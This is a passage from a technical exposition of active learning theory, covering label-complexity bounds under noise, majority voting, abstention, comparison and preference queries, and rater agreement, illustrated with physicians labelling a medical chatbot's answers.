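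A² is also hard to run, because the learner has to keep track of every candidate in the class. Dasgupta and colleagues' agnostic version of selective sampling avoids this by making the same two training runs as with perfect labels, one for each possible mark on the new output. Neither run has to fit all the data, so the learner compares their numbers of mistakes. Suppose that after 1,000 answers the better run makes 40 mistakes, the worse one makes 90, and the confidence margin is 30 mistakes. The gap of 50 exceeds the margin, so the learner records the better run's mark without requesting a label from a physician. If the counts were 40 and 41, it would request one. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this method never takes more labels than the usual bound for passive learning.

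The margin is difficult to get right because the learner asked mostly about borderline cases, so the labelled answers are no longer a random sample. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) corrects this bias by weighting the labels instead. The learner asks about each answer with some probability p, which is higher the more the remaining candidates disagree about it, and counts any label it gets 1/p times. A labelled answer that had a 10% chance of being chosen therefore counts as ten answers. The weighted error is correct on average for every candidate, but small values of p make it noisy, so p has to be chosen carefully. Beygelzimer and colleagues also criticise methods like A² for relying on confidence bounds that are often loose in practice, which leads the learner to ask for more labels than it needs.

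### Labels needed in the agnostic case

Leaving out constants and logarithms, a passive learner in the agnostic case needs

d(ν + ε)/ε²

labels. When ν is zero, this reduces to the d/ε of the separable case.

An active learner examines roughly as many outputs but asks about only some of them. With perfect labels, the share it asks about keeps falling as the disagreement region shrinks. Noise stops the shrinking. Two rules that each err on a share ν of outputs can differ from each other on up to 2ν of them, and until the learner knows which is better, it has to keep both. The region therefore levels off at a size of about θν, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. Multiplying the number of outputs by the share the learner asks about gives a leading term of

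θ · dν²/ε².

Dasgupta and colleagues obtained this form, while the earlier analysis of A² had θ² in place of θ. In 2025, Hanneke removed θ from the leading term, which leaves dν²/ε². The table evaluates all four expressions for d = 100, ε = 1% and θ = 10, which is roughly the value for linear rules through the centre of a sphere in 100 dimensions when outputs are spread evenly over it.

| Bound, without constants and logarithms | ν = 10% | ν = 1% |
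|---|---|---|
| Passive learning, d(ν + ε)/ε² | 110,000 | 20,000 |
| A², θ²dν²/ε² | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Dasgupta and colleagues, θdν²/ε² | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Hanneke (2025), dν²/ε² | 10,000 | 100 |

At ν = 10%, the older bounds give almost no reason to prefer active learning. A² wouldn't need a million labels, since Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, notes that it never does significantly worse than passive learning, but its guarantee is no better than the passive one. Under Hanneke's newer result, which removes θ, the ratio of active to passive labels is about ν when ε is much smaller than ν, so the active learner needs about a tenth as many labels. This result holds for every hypothesis class, whereas the earlier general bounds showed an advantage only where θ was small enough. The advantage shrinks as the raters get noisier, and at ν = 40% active learning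 would reduce the number of labels by a factor of 2.5.

The factor of θ can still appear in harder problems. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) considers a classifier that has to do well on each of G groups, such as children or pregnant patients. The leading term in its bound on the number of labels is G · dθ²ν²/ε², times a squared logarithm.

The figure of 100 labels at ν = 1% is less reliable than the 10,000 at ν = 10%, because the expression contains only the leading term and the omitted terms may be larger when ν is this small. If ν were zero, the leading term would be zero, but the learner would still need labels to find a narrow range of bad answers that could be anywhere. For d = 100, ε = 1% and an infinite star number, Hanneke and Yang's bounds for separable data range from 100 labels to about 10,000, before constants and logarithms. So a developer with very clean labels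 may need 200 times fewer labels than with passive learning, or almost as many, depending on how the bad answers are spread.

### Why the saving isn't exponential

Kääriäinen proved that no algorithm can get rid of ν²/ε². For any hypothesis class and any ν larger than ε, there are data on which every active learner needs at least on the order of ν²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised this lower bound to dν²/ε² for ν between 2ε and 25%.

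Their proof constructs a difficult dataset. With the table's values of ν = 10%, ε = 1% and d = 100, the chatbot gives 100 types of answer, and the class includes a classifier for every possible way of labeling them. One common type makes up 76% of all answers and is always acceptable. The other 99 types share the remaining 24%, and physicians split about 58 to 42 on each, in a direction the learner doesn't know. The best classifier matches the majority on every type but still contradicts 42% of the labels on the rare types, or 10% of all labels. To come within 1% of it, the learner has to identify the majority on about three quarters of the rare types. Each takes on the order of 12² = 144 labels, because the majority's share is only about a twelfth above one half. For 99 types that makes about 14,000 labels, the same order as the 10,000 in the table.

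A passive learner has the same 99 near-ties to resolve, but 76% of its labels go to the common type, where labels add nothing after the first few. Skipping that type is an active learner's only advantage, because no choice of questions can make a 58–42 split easier to detect.

The proven minimum is much lower than 14,000, though, because the proof uses a constant of 1/125. It shows only that about 114 labels are too few to succeed more than half the time. The expressions show how the number of labels changes with ν and ε, but they are a poor basis for setting a budget.

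For a fixed ν of 10%, cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% raises the active leading term from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and the passive one from 110,000 to about 10 million. With perfect labels, binary search would need only about three more labels for the same cut. When ε is 10%, the active leading term is 100. So an active learner may reach a total error of 20% with few labels, then need a hundred times as many to reach 11%.

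Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, study the case that needs fewer labels, where the learner only has to reach an error within a constant factor of ν. They compare their algorithm with the best possible one for the same class and distribution of outputs. They don't use θ to bound the number of labels, because algorithms whose guarantees depend on it are known to waste labels on some data. If the best algorithm needs m labels, theirs needs on the order of m · log|H|, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. For a class of a million rules, log|H| is about 14. They also show that improving on this factor in general is NP-hard, so no efficient method for doing so is likely to exist.

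### Asking several raters about the same output

Instead of using an algorithm that tolerates wrong labels, a developer can try to correct them by asking several physicians about each answer and taking a majority vote. If each physician independently errs on 20% of answers, a majority of three is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or 10.4%. The same calculation for five physicians gives 5.8%.

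In general, a majority of k independent labels is wrong with probability at most e^(−k(1−2η)²/2). To get this below a chosen level δ′, it is enough to take

k = 2 ln(1/δ′)/(1 − 2η)².

The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 2.8 at η = 20%, 25 at η = 40% and 2,500 at η = 49%. Reducing δ′ takes few extra labels, since it appears only inside a logarithm, but correcting for raters who are close to guessing takes a very large number.

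Binary search can still work if a majority vote of physicians decides each answer. At η = 20%, the majority of seventeen physicians is wrong about 0.26% of the time, so all twelve majorities are about 97% likely to be right. That takes 204 labels, still far fewer than the 3,689 that passive learning needs with perfect labels. If η rises to 40%, then by the formula each answer needs nine times as many physicians, which removes at least half of the advantage.

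This works because η is the same everywhere. Zhu and Nowak point out that with a single type of answer and bounded noise, the number of labels depends only on how far the noise is from 50% and on the confidence required, not on ε. But when physicians are least sure near the cut-off, binary search moves toward the answers on which they split most evenly, so each step needs more votes than the last. Balcan and colleagues call active learning strategies "noise seeking" for this reason.

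Such a learner may also use votes on answers where the verdict doesn't matter. If physicians split exactly 50–50 on a type of answer, either verdict is equally good, but a learner that requests a vote whenever it is uncertain will keep requesting votes on that type forever. Zhu and Nowak prove that for any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which every learner of this kind has an excess error of at least the order of 1/B, because it has neglected answers where the verdict did matter.

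### When raters share a mistake

The majority-vote calculation requires independent errors. Suppose each physician again errs on 20% of answers, but all physicians make the same mistake on 10% of answers and err independently, at a rate of one in nine, on the other 90%. A majority of three now errs on 13.1% of answers and a majority of five on 11.0%, compared with 10.4% and 5.8% when all errors were independent. No number of votes gets the error below 10%. The individual error rate is 20% in both cases, so a developer can't predict from it alone how much voting will help.

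If most but not all physicians share the mistake, majority voting makes a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose a recommended dose has changed, and 70% of physicians still believe in the old one and reject an answer that gives the new dose. The probability of a wrong verdict on that answer is 70% with one physician, 78% with a majority vote of three, and 84% with five, and it approaches 100% as more physicians vote.

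The guarantees for A² and its successors still hold here, since they assume nothing about where the noise comes from. But they bound error measured against the raters' own labels. If physicians consistently reject the new dose when it is correct, a classifier that also rejects it has no error by this definition, so the learner converges on the physicians' mistake.

Let s be the share of outputs on which the majority verdict is wrong, and e the share on which the finished classifier differs from the majority verdict. The classifier's true error then lies between s − e and s + e. Suppose the majority is wrong only on answers with the new dose, which make up 4% of the total. If the classifier matches the majority on all but 1% of answers, its true error is between 3% and 5%. More labels can reduce e, but they don't change s.

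Shared mistakes also look like good data. When every physician follows the same outdated rule, their labels agree, repeated questions get the same answer, and a simple classifier may fit the labels perfectly. This is an easy, low-noise case by every quantity in the theorems. To detect the mistake, the developer needs information from outside this group of raters, such as the current dosing guideline. Researchers can measure how often physicians and other raters disagree, but agreement alone doesn't rule out a shared error.

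### Letting the classifier abstain

The lower bounds all rely on near-ties, where the learner has to work out which of two almost equally good verdicts is better. A developer may not care about that difference. If physicians split 51–49 on an answer, it may make more sense for the classifier to leave the decision to a person.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy showed that this option brings back exponential savings in the agnostic case wherever θ stays bounded as ε shrinks. They measure a classifier by an error that Chow proposed in 1970, which charges a fixed price for each abstention:

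err_γ(h) = P(h answers and is wrong) + (1/2 − γ) · P(h abstains).

With γ = 0.01, an abstention counts as 0.49 of a mistake, slightly less than the 0.5 expected from a random guess. A classifier that is wrong on 50 answers in 1,000 and abstains on 100 has a Chow error of 5% + 0.49 · 10% = 9.9%. The guarantee is that the Chow error exceeds ν, the ordinary error of the best classifier in the class, which never abstains, by at most ε.

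The simplest example has one type of answer, on which physicians split 51–49 in an unknown direction. A learner that must pick a side needs on the order of 10,000 labels to find the majority. The right choice still has an error of 49%, and the penalty for abstaining is also 49%, so a learner that abstains matches the best classifier without any labels.

Zhu and Nowak turned this into a computationally efficient algorithm. For each answer, their learner uses the labels so far to keep a range of plausible values for the probability that a physician would accept it. It requests a label only when that range includes 50% and extends beyond the 49–51% band. If the whole range is on one side of 50%, the majority verdict is already settled. If the whole range is within the band, the classifier abstains, so the learner doesn't get stuck on ties. The main version assumes that the learner's class of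 models contains the true probabilities, but Zhu and Nowak also give an extension for cases where it doesn't.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's bound on the number of labels is on the order of

(θd/γ²) · log²(d/(γεδ)),

and Zhu and Nowak's has a similar form, with somewhat different measures in place of θ and d. Since ε appears only in the logarithm, the growth is nearly as slow as in the best separable cases. But 1/γ² is 10,000 when γ = 0.01. With d = 100, that makes a million labels before θ and the logarithm, compared with a leading term of 10,000 for the agnostic learner at ν = 10% and ε = 1%. Ignoring θ and logarithms, the abstaining learner has the better bound only when ε is below γν, which is 0.1% here. At γ = 0.1, where an abstention costs 0.4 of a mistake, the two bounds meet at ε = 1%. So for the error rates a developer is likely to aim at, abstention improves the guarantee only if the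 developer is willing to let the classifier decline fairly freely.

A physician also has to review the answers the classifier declines to label, or the chatbot has to withhold them. The guarantee limits their number, because the penalty for abstentions alone can't exceed ν + ε. With ν = 10%, ε = 1% and γ = 0.01, the classifier may abstain on up to 0.11/0.49, or 22%, of answers. With ν = 1%, the limit is about 4%. On a million answers, these limits are roughly 224,000 and 41,000 abstentions. If the developer replaced each abstention with a coin flip, the error would rise by γ per declined answer, or at most 0.22 percentage points overall in the first case.

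Zhu and Nowak's classifier abstains only where physicians really do split almost evenly, not on questions that are merely unfamiliar. When η(x) is at most 25% everywhere, abstaining with a penalty of 0.49 would always be worse than answering, and their classifier never abstains. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's classifier rarely abstains in that case.

Zhu and Nowak show that the saving disappears if the classifier has to come within ε of the best classifier that may also abstain. The learner would then have to distinguish splits just inside the 49–51% band from those just outside it. This is as hard as telling which side of 50% a split falls on, so the number of labels goes back to the order of 1/ε². Abstention reduces the labels needed for near-ties only because the guarantee doesn't penalise abstaining a little too often or too rarely.

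In all these versions, including the one for neural networks in *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (2022), the classifier abstains where raters are almost evenly divided. If 70% of physicians reject the new dose, the split is far outside the range where the classifier abstains, so it will confidently reject the dose too.

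## What theorems say about other kinds of question

So far the learner has only been able to ask a rater whether an output is acceptable. If it could ask any yes/no question, it could halve the list of candidate rules each time and find the right one among a million with 20 questions. But no physician can say whether the right rule is among a given 500,000. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) cites work from 1992 in which algorithms that could choose from too wide a range of questions did poorly in practice. Theorists have therefore looked for questions that a person can still answer but that give the learner more information than a verdict does.

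### Asking for a mistake

When bad answers are rare and could be anywhere, most labels go to finding the first one. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016), Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues let the learner ask a person to find it. In a search query, the person looks for an output that every remaining candidate classifier gets wrong and returns it with its correct label, or reports that there is none.

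In the example of the chatbot that errs for one unknown range of ages, suppose the learner starts with the accept-everything rule as its only candidate. A physician searches the logs and finds a bad answer about a 62-year-old. The range must then include 62, and two binary searches find its ends. The number of labels falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), because the disagreement coefficient θ is now at most 4. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the example of a hate-speech filter, where a web search quickly finds hate speech that may be missing from a random batch of text.

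The person has to find a mistake that all the candidate rules share, because a mistake by one rule may reveal very little. If the current rule rejects ages 60 to 65 and the bad answers cover ages 60 to 66, finding a bad answer about a 66-year-old moves one end of the range by only a year. A shared mistake shows that the whole class of rules is too simple. The algorithm starts with the simplest class and moves to a richer one only when a search finds a mistake. If the bad answers fall in k separate age ranges, it needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 13 for three ranges and an error of 0.1%. The number of labels grows at most polynomially in k and log(1/ε).

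In these counts, a search is one question, however long it takes. In a later version of the algorithm, a search counts as τ labels, and the total is at most about twice the number of necessary labels plus kτ. If 1% of answers are bad, random labelling needs 100 labels on average to find the first bad one, so a search for that answer alone is worthwhile if it takes the physician less time than those 100 labels.

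The theorem also relies on the person being right when they report that the classifier has no mistakes left. A physician who looks for an hour and finds no mistakes hasn't shown that none exist. Answering a search query therefore requires the person to verify the classifier, and the theorem doesn't count that work.

Search still helps when ordinary labels are noisy, provided that the examples people find are labelled as the best rule would label them. Beygelzimer and colleagues think this is reasonable because the person can choose an example whose label is not in doubt. But with noisy labels, the bound on the number of ordinary labels contains a factor of 1 + ν²/ε², which is 101 when ν is 10% and ε is 1%. Search reduces the number of labels spent on finding rare mistakes, but it doesn't make near-ties easier to settle.

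### Asking which output is worse

A rater may also be able to say which of two outputs is worse. Kane and colleagues assume that the correct rule gives each output x a score f(x) and accepts the output if the score is positive. In a comparison query, the rater says which of two outputs has the higher score.

Suppose each answer is described by two numbers and the correct rule is a straight line in the plane. With labels alone, the learner may have to ask about every answer. With comparisons, it draws 30 answers at random, has them all labelled, and uses comparisons to find the accepted answer q that comes closest to being rejected. It then takes two other accepted answers, p and r. Both score at least as high as q, and the score is linear, so for any a and b that are zero or more,

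f(q + a(p − q) + b(r − q)) = f(q) + a[f(p) − f(q)] + b[f(r) − f(q)] ≥ f(q) > 0.

The learner can therefore accept every answer in the wedge that starts at q and opens towards p and r. It does the same on the rejected side. Each round takes at most 60 questions and has at least a 50% chance of settling half of the remaining answers. For a pool of 100,000 answers, the average total is at most about 2,000 questions.

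Kane and colleagues use the inference dimension to measure how far such inferences can go. It is the smallest number k such that, among any k outputs, the learner can work out the label of at least one from labels and comparisons of the others. For threshold rules on a risk score, k is 3. If all three outputs have the same label, the outer two determine the middle one. If the labels in order of increasing risk are "acceptable, acceptable, unacceptable", the middle label determines the first, and if they are "acceptable, unacceptable, unacceptable", it determines the last. Two outputs aren't enough, because when the safer one is acceptable and the riskier one is unacceptable, neither label determines the other. For straight lines in the plane, k is 5.

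If the inference dimension is k, a learner can label n outputs with on the order of k · log k · log n questions, and in the worst case it needs at least on the order of k. If k is infinite, some data require on the order of 1/ε questions. Without comparisons, k equals Hanneke and Yang's star number plus one, so the inference dimension extends their measure to richer questions.

When outputs have three numbers instead of two, k becomes infinite. Kane and colleagues prove this with a set of points in which a linear rule can reject any single point without changing the comparisons among the others. In the age-range example, comparisons would help if the chatbot's answers got gradually worse as the patient's age approached the bad range. Physicians could say that an acceptable answer about a 40-year-old is worse than one about a 30-year-old, and the learner could then search in the right direction.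 But if the answers are perfect outside the range, all acceptable answers tie, and comparing them doesn't show which direction to search.

Two restrictions make k finite again. If B bits are enough to write down each output, the number of questions is on the order of B · log n, up to smaller logarithms. If every output keeps some distance from the boundary, the number is on the order of

d · log(ρ/γ) · log n,

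where ρ is the length of the longest list of numbers and γ is the smallest distance to the boundary. With 3,072 numbers per answer, ρ/γ = 100 and a pool of 100,000, this formula gives about 163,000 questions, which is more than it takes to label the whole pool. The missing constants could change the figure, but the theorem doesn't promise a saving for rules this large.

### When comparisons are wrong

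Kane and colleagues' learner treats every answer as correct, so one reversed comparison can give it the wrong q and make the wedge mislabel many outputs. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, fix this for raters who are right more often than not on every question, and for raters whose accuracy falls towards 50% as two outputs get closer in quality. Their learner sorts a sample using the noisy comparisons, then keeps a smaller set whose labels and order are very probably right before drawing inferences. They assume that a rater always gives the same answer to the same question, so the learner can't correct a mistake by asking again.

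The resulting classifier very probably never contradicts the best possible rule for predicting the raters' answers, though it answers "don't know" on a small share of outputs. It therefore reproduces any error that most raters share. Labels alone can't always provide this guarantee. Hopkins and colleagues show that no finite number of labels is enough for outputs spread evenly around a circle, even if every label is correct.

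In *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) allow comparisons to be wrong in any pattern, including cycles where A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Their method sorts a batch of outputs by comparisons and cuts the sorted list into groups. It then runs a binary search over the groups, collecting a few labels from each group it visits and taking a majority vote. Comparisons turn any hypothesis class into a threshold problem, so the number of labels no longer depends on d or θ.

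Comparisons reduce the total number of questions less than they reduce the number of labels. If ν is at most on the order of ε, learning from labels alone takes on the order of dθ questions, or 1,000 for d = 100 and θ = 10. With comparisons, the learner needs only a handful of labels but still about 1,000 comparisons, so the developer gains only if a comparison is cheaper than a label. Under Tsybakov noise, the total can fall too. For a moderate version (κ = 1.5 in the paper's notation) and ε = 1%, the formulas give 100,000 labels without comparisons and about 2,000 questions with them, of which 100 are labels.

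This requires extremely accurate comparisons. In the first case, Xu and colleagues' method tolerates wrong comparisons on a share of pairs of the order of ε², which is one pair in 10,000 when ε is 1%. In the Tsybakov example, it is one in a million. They count a comparison as wrong only if the rater prefers an unacceptable output to an acceptable one, but the requirement is still severe. Suppose physicians reverse every pair that combines the worst 1% of acceptable answers with the mildest 1% of unacceptable ones (both as shares of all answers). That affects only two random pairs in 10,000, but it swaps the two groups in the sorted list, so every cut-off misclassifies at least 1% of answers.

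Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, study when a developer should collect comparisons instead of labels. Their model predicts a number, such as demand at a given price, and has s relevant coefficients. If people choose the better of two options with an accuracy that always stays a fixed distance above 50%, the last stage of learning needs on the order of s · log(1/(δε)) comparisons. Whether comparisons are more useful than additional labels depends on the ratio of the noise in the labels to the accuracy of the comparisons, and they are more useful when the labels are very noisy. The theorem assumes that people compare the model's coefficients directly, which Cao and Bayati consider impractical, so they propose comparisons of concrete predictions instead.

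### Preference pairs

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback often show a rater two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) bounds the number of such questions. In each round, the learner receives a prompt, proposes two answers and decides whether to ask a rater to compare them. Each answer has a hidden reward r, a weighted sum of d known features. The rater prefers the first answer with probability μ(r₁ − r₂), where μ is an increasing function. The model therefore includes rater noise, with raters choosing almost at random between answers with similar rewards.

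The bound depends on the gap Δ, which is the smallest difference in reward, over all prompts, between a prompt's best answer and any worse one. If one prompt has answers with rewards 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, its differences are 0.3 and 0.7. If another has answers with rewards 0.80 and 0.75, its difference is 0.05, so Δ is at most 0.05 for the whole problem.

Ji and colleagues' learner needs on the order of

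d²/Δ²

questions, up to logarithms, no matter how many rounds follow. It keeps a measure u of how poorly earlier questions cover the difference between the two answers. The error in the estimated reward difference is at most about √d · u, so the learner can stop asking about pairs once u is below roughly Δ/√d. Each question also reduces later values of u, and a standard argument limits the sum of u² over all the questions to the order of d. Dividing d by (Δ/√d)² gives d²/Δ².

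For d = 100 and Δ = 0.1, the formula gives a million questions, and halving Δ quadruples that number. The theorem only requires Δ to be above zero, and Δ can be tiny because a language model can easily write two answers that differ by one harmless word.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start with a fixed pool of pairs, and their learner has to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair. They also write Δ for the gap, but theirs is the smallest difference in reward within any pair in the pool, including pairs in which neither answer is the best. Their bound doesn't depend on Δ alone. Let z be the difference in features within a pair, θ* the true weights, and λ the way the learner divides its questions among the pairs. The number of questions is then on the order of

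min over λ of max over z of V(z, λ)/(z · θ*)²,

up to logarithms, where V(z, λ) is the variance with which one question, drawn according to λ, estimates the pair's difference in reward. A pair needs a precise estimate only if its two rewards are close.

Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a difference of 1 and the last has a difference of 0.1. Leaving out constants, each of the 99 needs one question and the close pair needs 1/0.1² = 100, for a total of 199. Common designs for choosing questions aim for equal precision on every pair, which would take 100 questions per pair, or 10,000 in total. Zhao and Jun's learner instead estimates each difference as it goes and checks whether the range of plausible values includes zero. A range from 0.5 to 2.5 is enough to identify the winner, while a range from −0.1 to 0.3 requires another question, even though it is much narrower. Zhao and Jun prove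 that, for the usual logistic model of choices, the leading term is the best possible up to a constant that depends on how large the differences can get.

The near-ties still require many answers, because Zhao and Jun's learner has to get every pair right. A difference of 0.04 in the logistic model corresponds to a 51–49 split, which again takes on the order of 10,000 answers. The bound also assumes that raters' preferences don't change. In the simulations of *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), choosing the comparisons helped with unstable preferences only if the instability was small.

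Preference pairs also can't show whether either answer is acceptable. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all the preferences unchanged, so the rewards have no natural cut-off. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel out of every pair, so the learner can't tell whether some kinds of medical question produce worse answers than others. A developer who trains a classifier on preferences must still collect some labels of whether individual answers are acceptable. If the learned rewards order all answers correctly, placing the cut-off is a threshold problem and takes a dozen correct labels, or a few hundred noisy ones.

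### Picking from a list and ranking it

A yes/no label carries at most one bit of information, so a learner that needs a certain number of bits to identify the right rule can ask fewer questions if each answer carries more. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies two richer kinds of question. In a selection query, the rater picks the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring item from a list and labels it. With four items there are eight possible responses, which carry at most three bits. In a ranking query, the rater orders the whole list and marks the last positive item. Four items have 24 orders and five places for the mark, so there are 120 possible responses, which carry at most 6.9 bits.

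Martín-Urcelay and colleagues prove bounds on the expected number of questions needed to bring the learner's uncertainty below a set level. The bounds depend on the type of question and on d. They assume that a person's score for an item is a linear function of the item's features plus random noise, so that the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with its score. They also simulated raters, using people's scores for the sentiment of words, and timed real people on the same kind of task. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

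| Question | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the cut-off | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs 85% fewer answers than labelling but takes slightly longer overall than selection. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues let the learner choose the question expected to give the most information per second, which saved more than 57% of the time compared with using labels alone.

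These times are for single words, which people read almost instantly. With medical answers, reading would take most of the time. If a physician has to read four long answers anyway, labelling all four yields up to four bits, more than the three from picking one. A ranking with a cut-off includes the four labels and adds the order of the answers, so it would be the better choice if sorting takes little extra time.

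Noise reduces all of these figures. A label that is wrong 20% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits of information instead of one. In the model behind the ranking query, people order items almost at random when the scores are close, so a ranking of four borderline answers may provide very little information.

### Asking whether the label is in a set

A developer who wants the classifier to name the fault in an answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed allergy, needs more than two labels. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, consider a learner that sees random examples and may ask one yes/no question about each, of the form "Is its label in this set?" The developer fixes in advance which sets the learner may ask about.

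To identify which of eight possible faults an output has, a learner that can ask about only one fault at a time may need seven questions, while one that can ask about any set of faults can halve the list each time and needs three. Hutton and colleagues define a query dimension D that adds up these numbers of questions over outputs whose labels the learner has to find separately. For 100 unrelated types of answer with eight possible faults each, D is 700 with single-fault questions and 300 with questions about any set.

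The learner provably needs at least on the order of D/ε examples, and D²/ε is enough, up to logarithmic factors. If the allowed questions can always split the remaining labels into two parts of similar size, D/ε is enough. Better questions reduce D but not the factor of 1/ε, because the learner can't choose which outputs to ask about. When the only labels are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", every useful question of this kind just asks for an ordinary label, so there is nothing to gain. These bounds assume that every answer is correct and that some rule in the class fits all the labels, so they don't cover noisy answers.

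### Raters who haven't made up their minds

Everything so far assumes that the rater always answers. A physician who sees an AI output with the right dose but no advice to see a doctor may not know whether it counts as acceptable. After seeing several such outputs, she may settle on a policy and apply it from then on. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) models this with a region of outputs on which the rater at first says "I don't know". Each time she sees a new output from the region, she has a probability β of an epiphany, after which she can label the entire region. The model is based on earlier observations of people building text classifiers. In a task about cooking, for instance, they had to work out separately how to treat cooking supplies and culinary services.

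Their algorithm is selective sampling with one change: when the rater abstains, the learner discards nothing and goes on to another output. With correct labels and one unclear region, the extra cost has two parts. The learner may first have to learn the part of the problem that the rater already understands, and it may need a further

(3/β) · ln(4/δ)

questions because of the wait for the epiphany. With β = 5% and δ = 5%, this second part is about 263 questions, although the epiphany itself takes only 20 on average. If the unclear region holds at most half of the target error, the learner can finish without resolving it.

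Active learning still works with this kind of rater when labels are noisy, but waiting for answers takes more queries. The learner has to allow for all the answers it didn't get, so it keeps more candidate classifiers and asks about more outputs. With K unclear regions, the wait adds on the order of K/β queries when the data are separable. When ν is well above ε, that number is multiplied by ν/ε, which is 10 if ν is 10% and ε is 1%. Both bounds also include θ and logarithmic factors.

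The model optimistically assumes that the rater never guesses while she is unsure, that her epiphany covers the whole region at once, and that she never changes her mind afterwards. If a physician labelled the first few unclear answers one way and then adopted the opposite policy, the learner's data would contain wrong labels, with no abstentions to show that she had been unsure.

### Raters who gain from delay

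A rater paid per label has a reason to make the learner ask for more labels, especially if the finished classifier will replace her. Yan and Zhang (2024), in *The Human-AI Substitution Game*, study a rater who never lies but may decline to answer. She is paid for every label she gives, but only if the learner can identify the correct rule in the end.

Yan and Zhang prove that, for a pool of n outputs, a rater's abstentions can raise the number of paid labels from the order of log n to the order of n. For example, suppose exactly one of 1,000 age bands is bad, and the pool also contains ten special answers whose labels give the bad band's number in binary. An honest rater labels those ten, which is enough to identify the bad band. A strategic rater can decline all ten without breaking her contract, and the learner may then have to pay for 999 labels, one band at a time.

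The learner can use the contract to rule out candidates when the rater declines to label an output. In Yan and Zhang's example there are five candidate rules and three outputs. Rules 1 and 2 differ only on the first output, and so do rules 3 and 4. If the rater declines to label the first output, no later label can distinguish rule 1 from rule 2, or rule 3 from rule 4. But she gets paid only if the learner can identify the correct rule, so it must be rule 5. Yan and Zhang call the candidates that the learner could still identify the effective version space, and their algorithm always queries the output that splits this set most evenly. It pays for at most about ln|H| times as many labels as the best possible learner would in the worst case, where |H| is the number of rules. That learner faces the same strategic rater, so the algorithm can't reduce the number of labels to the ten needed with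 an honest rater.

This inference fails if the rater declines because she doesn't know the answer. If rule 1 is correct and she can't judge the first output, the learner will wrongly settle on rule 5. An abstention doesn't show which kind of rater gave it, and the best response differs between the two models. Under one, the learner should show an undecided rater more cases of the same kind, and under the other it should treat a strategic rater's silence as evidence. Yan and Zhang extend their analysis to noisy raters and to raters who abstain without a strategy. A developer could also remove the reward for extra labels by paying by the hour or for the finished job. However, an hourly rate still rewards delay, and neither method helps with a rater who fears being replaced.

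## How consistently people judge AI outputs

The theorems leave the noise rate η as a symbol, so a developer who wants to use them has to measure it. The simplest way is to give the same outputs to two raters and count how often their labels differ. If each rater independently gets a share η of the outputs wrong, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share

D = 2η(1 − η)

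of outputs. The physicians in HealthBench split on 22.5% of cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas report that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physicians, so D is about 22.5%. Solving for η gives 13%. This estimate assumes that physicians err independently of one another and equally often on every answer, and there is evidence against both assumptions.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs that two raters label the same way. It can be high even when the raters hardly agree about which outputs are bad. Suppose two physicians label the same 1,000 answers.

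| | Second physician accepts | Second physician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First physician accepts | 940 | 25 |
| First physician rejects | 25 | 10 |

They agree on 950 answers, or 95%. But each of them rejects 35 answers, and only 10 of those are the same.

Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for agreement by chance. Let p_o be the observed agreement, and let p_e be the agreement the two would reach if each kept their own rejection rate but picked the answers to reject at random. Here both accept 96.5% of answers and reject 3.5%, so

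p_e = 0.965² + 0.035² = 0.932

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) = (0.950 − 0.932)/(1 − 0.932) = 0.26.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low value matters to a developer training a filter because the second physician would dispute 25 of the 35 examples that the first labeled unacceptable.

The table is what we would expect if 1% of the answers were unacceptable and each physician mislabelled 2.6% of answers at random, so it doesn't show that the physicians were careless. If half the answers were unacceptable, physicians with the same error rate would still agree 95% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.90. Kappa therefore depends on how common unacceptable answers are as well as on how careful the raters are, so comparing it between datasets is risky. In HealthBench, where 77% of the physicians' verdicts were favourable, the published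 rates imply a kappa of roughly 0.37.

### Agreement by task and by rater

In MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark, people picked the better of two chatbot answers. Borgohain and Mariathas report that these raters agreed with one another more than 80% of the time. Studies from 2026 cover more specialised judgements.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians made 1,296 decisions about whether a model's clinical answers met set criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two separate groups of physicians on 82,500 such decisions about answers to Chinese medical cases. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI emotional support, and in *DeepSurvey* (2026), a panel of experts judged AI-written literature surveys. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses from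 language models.

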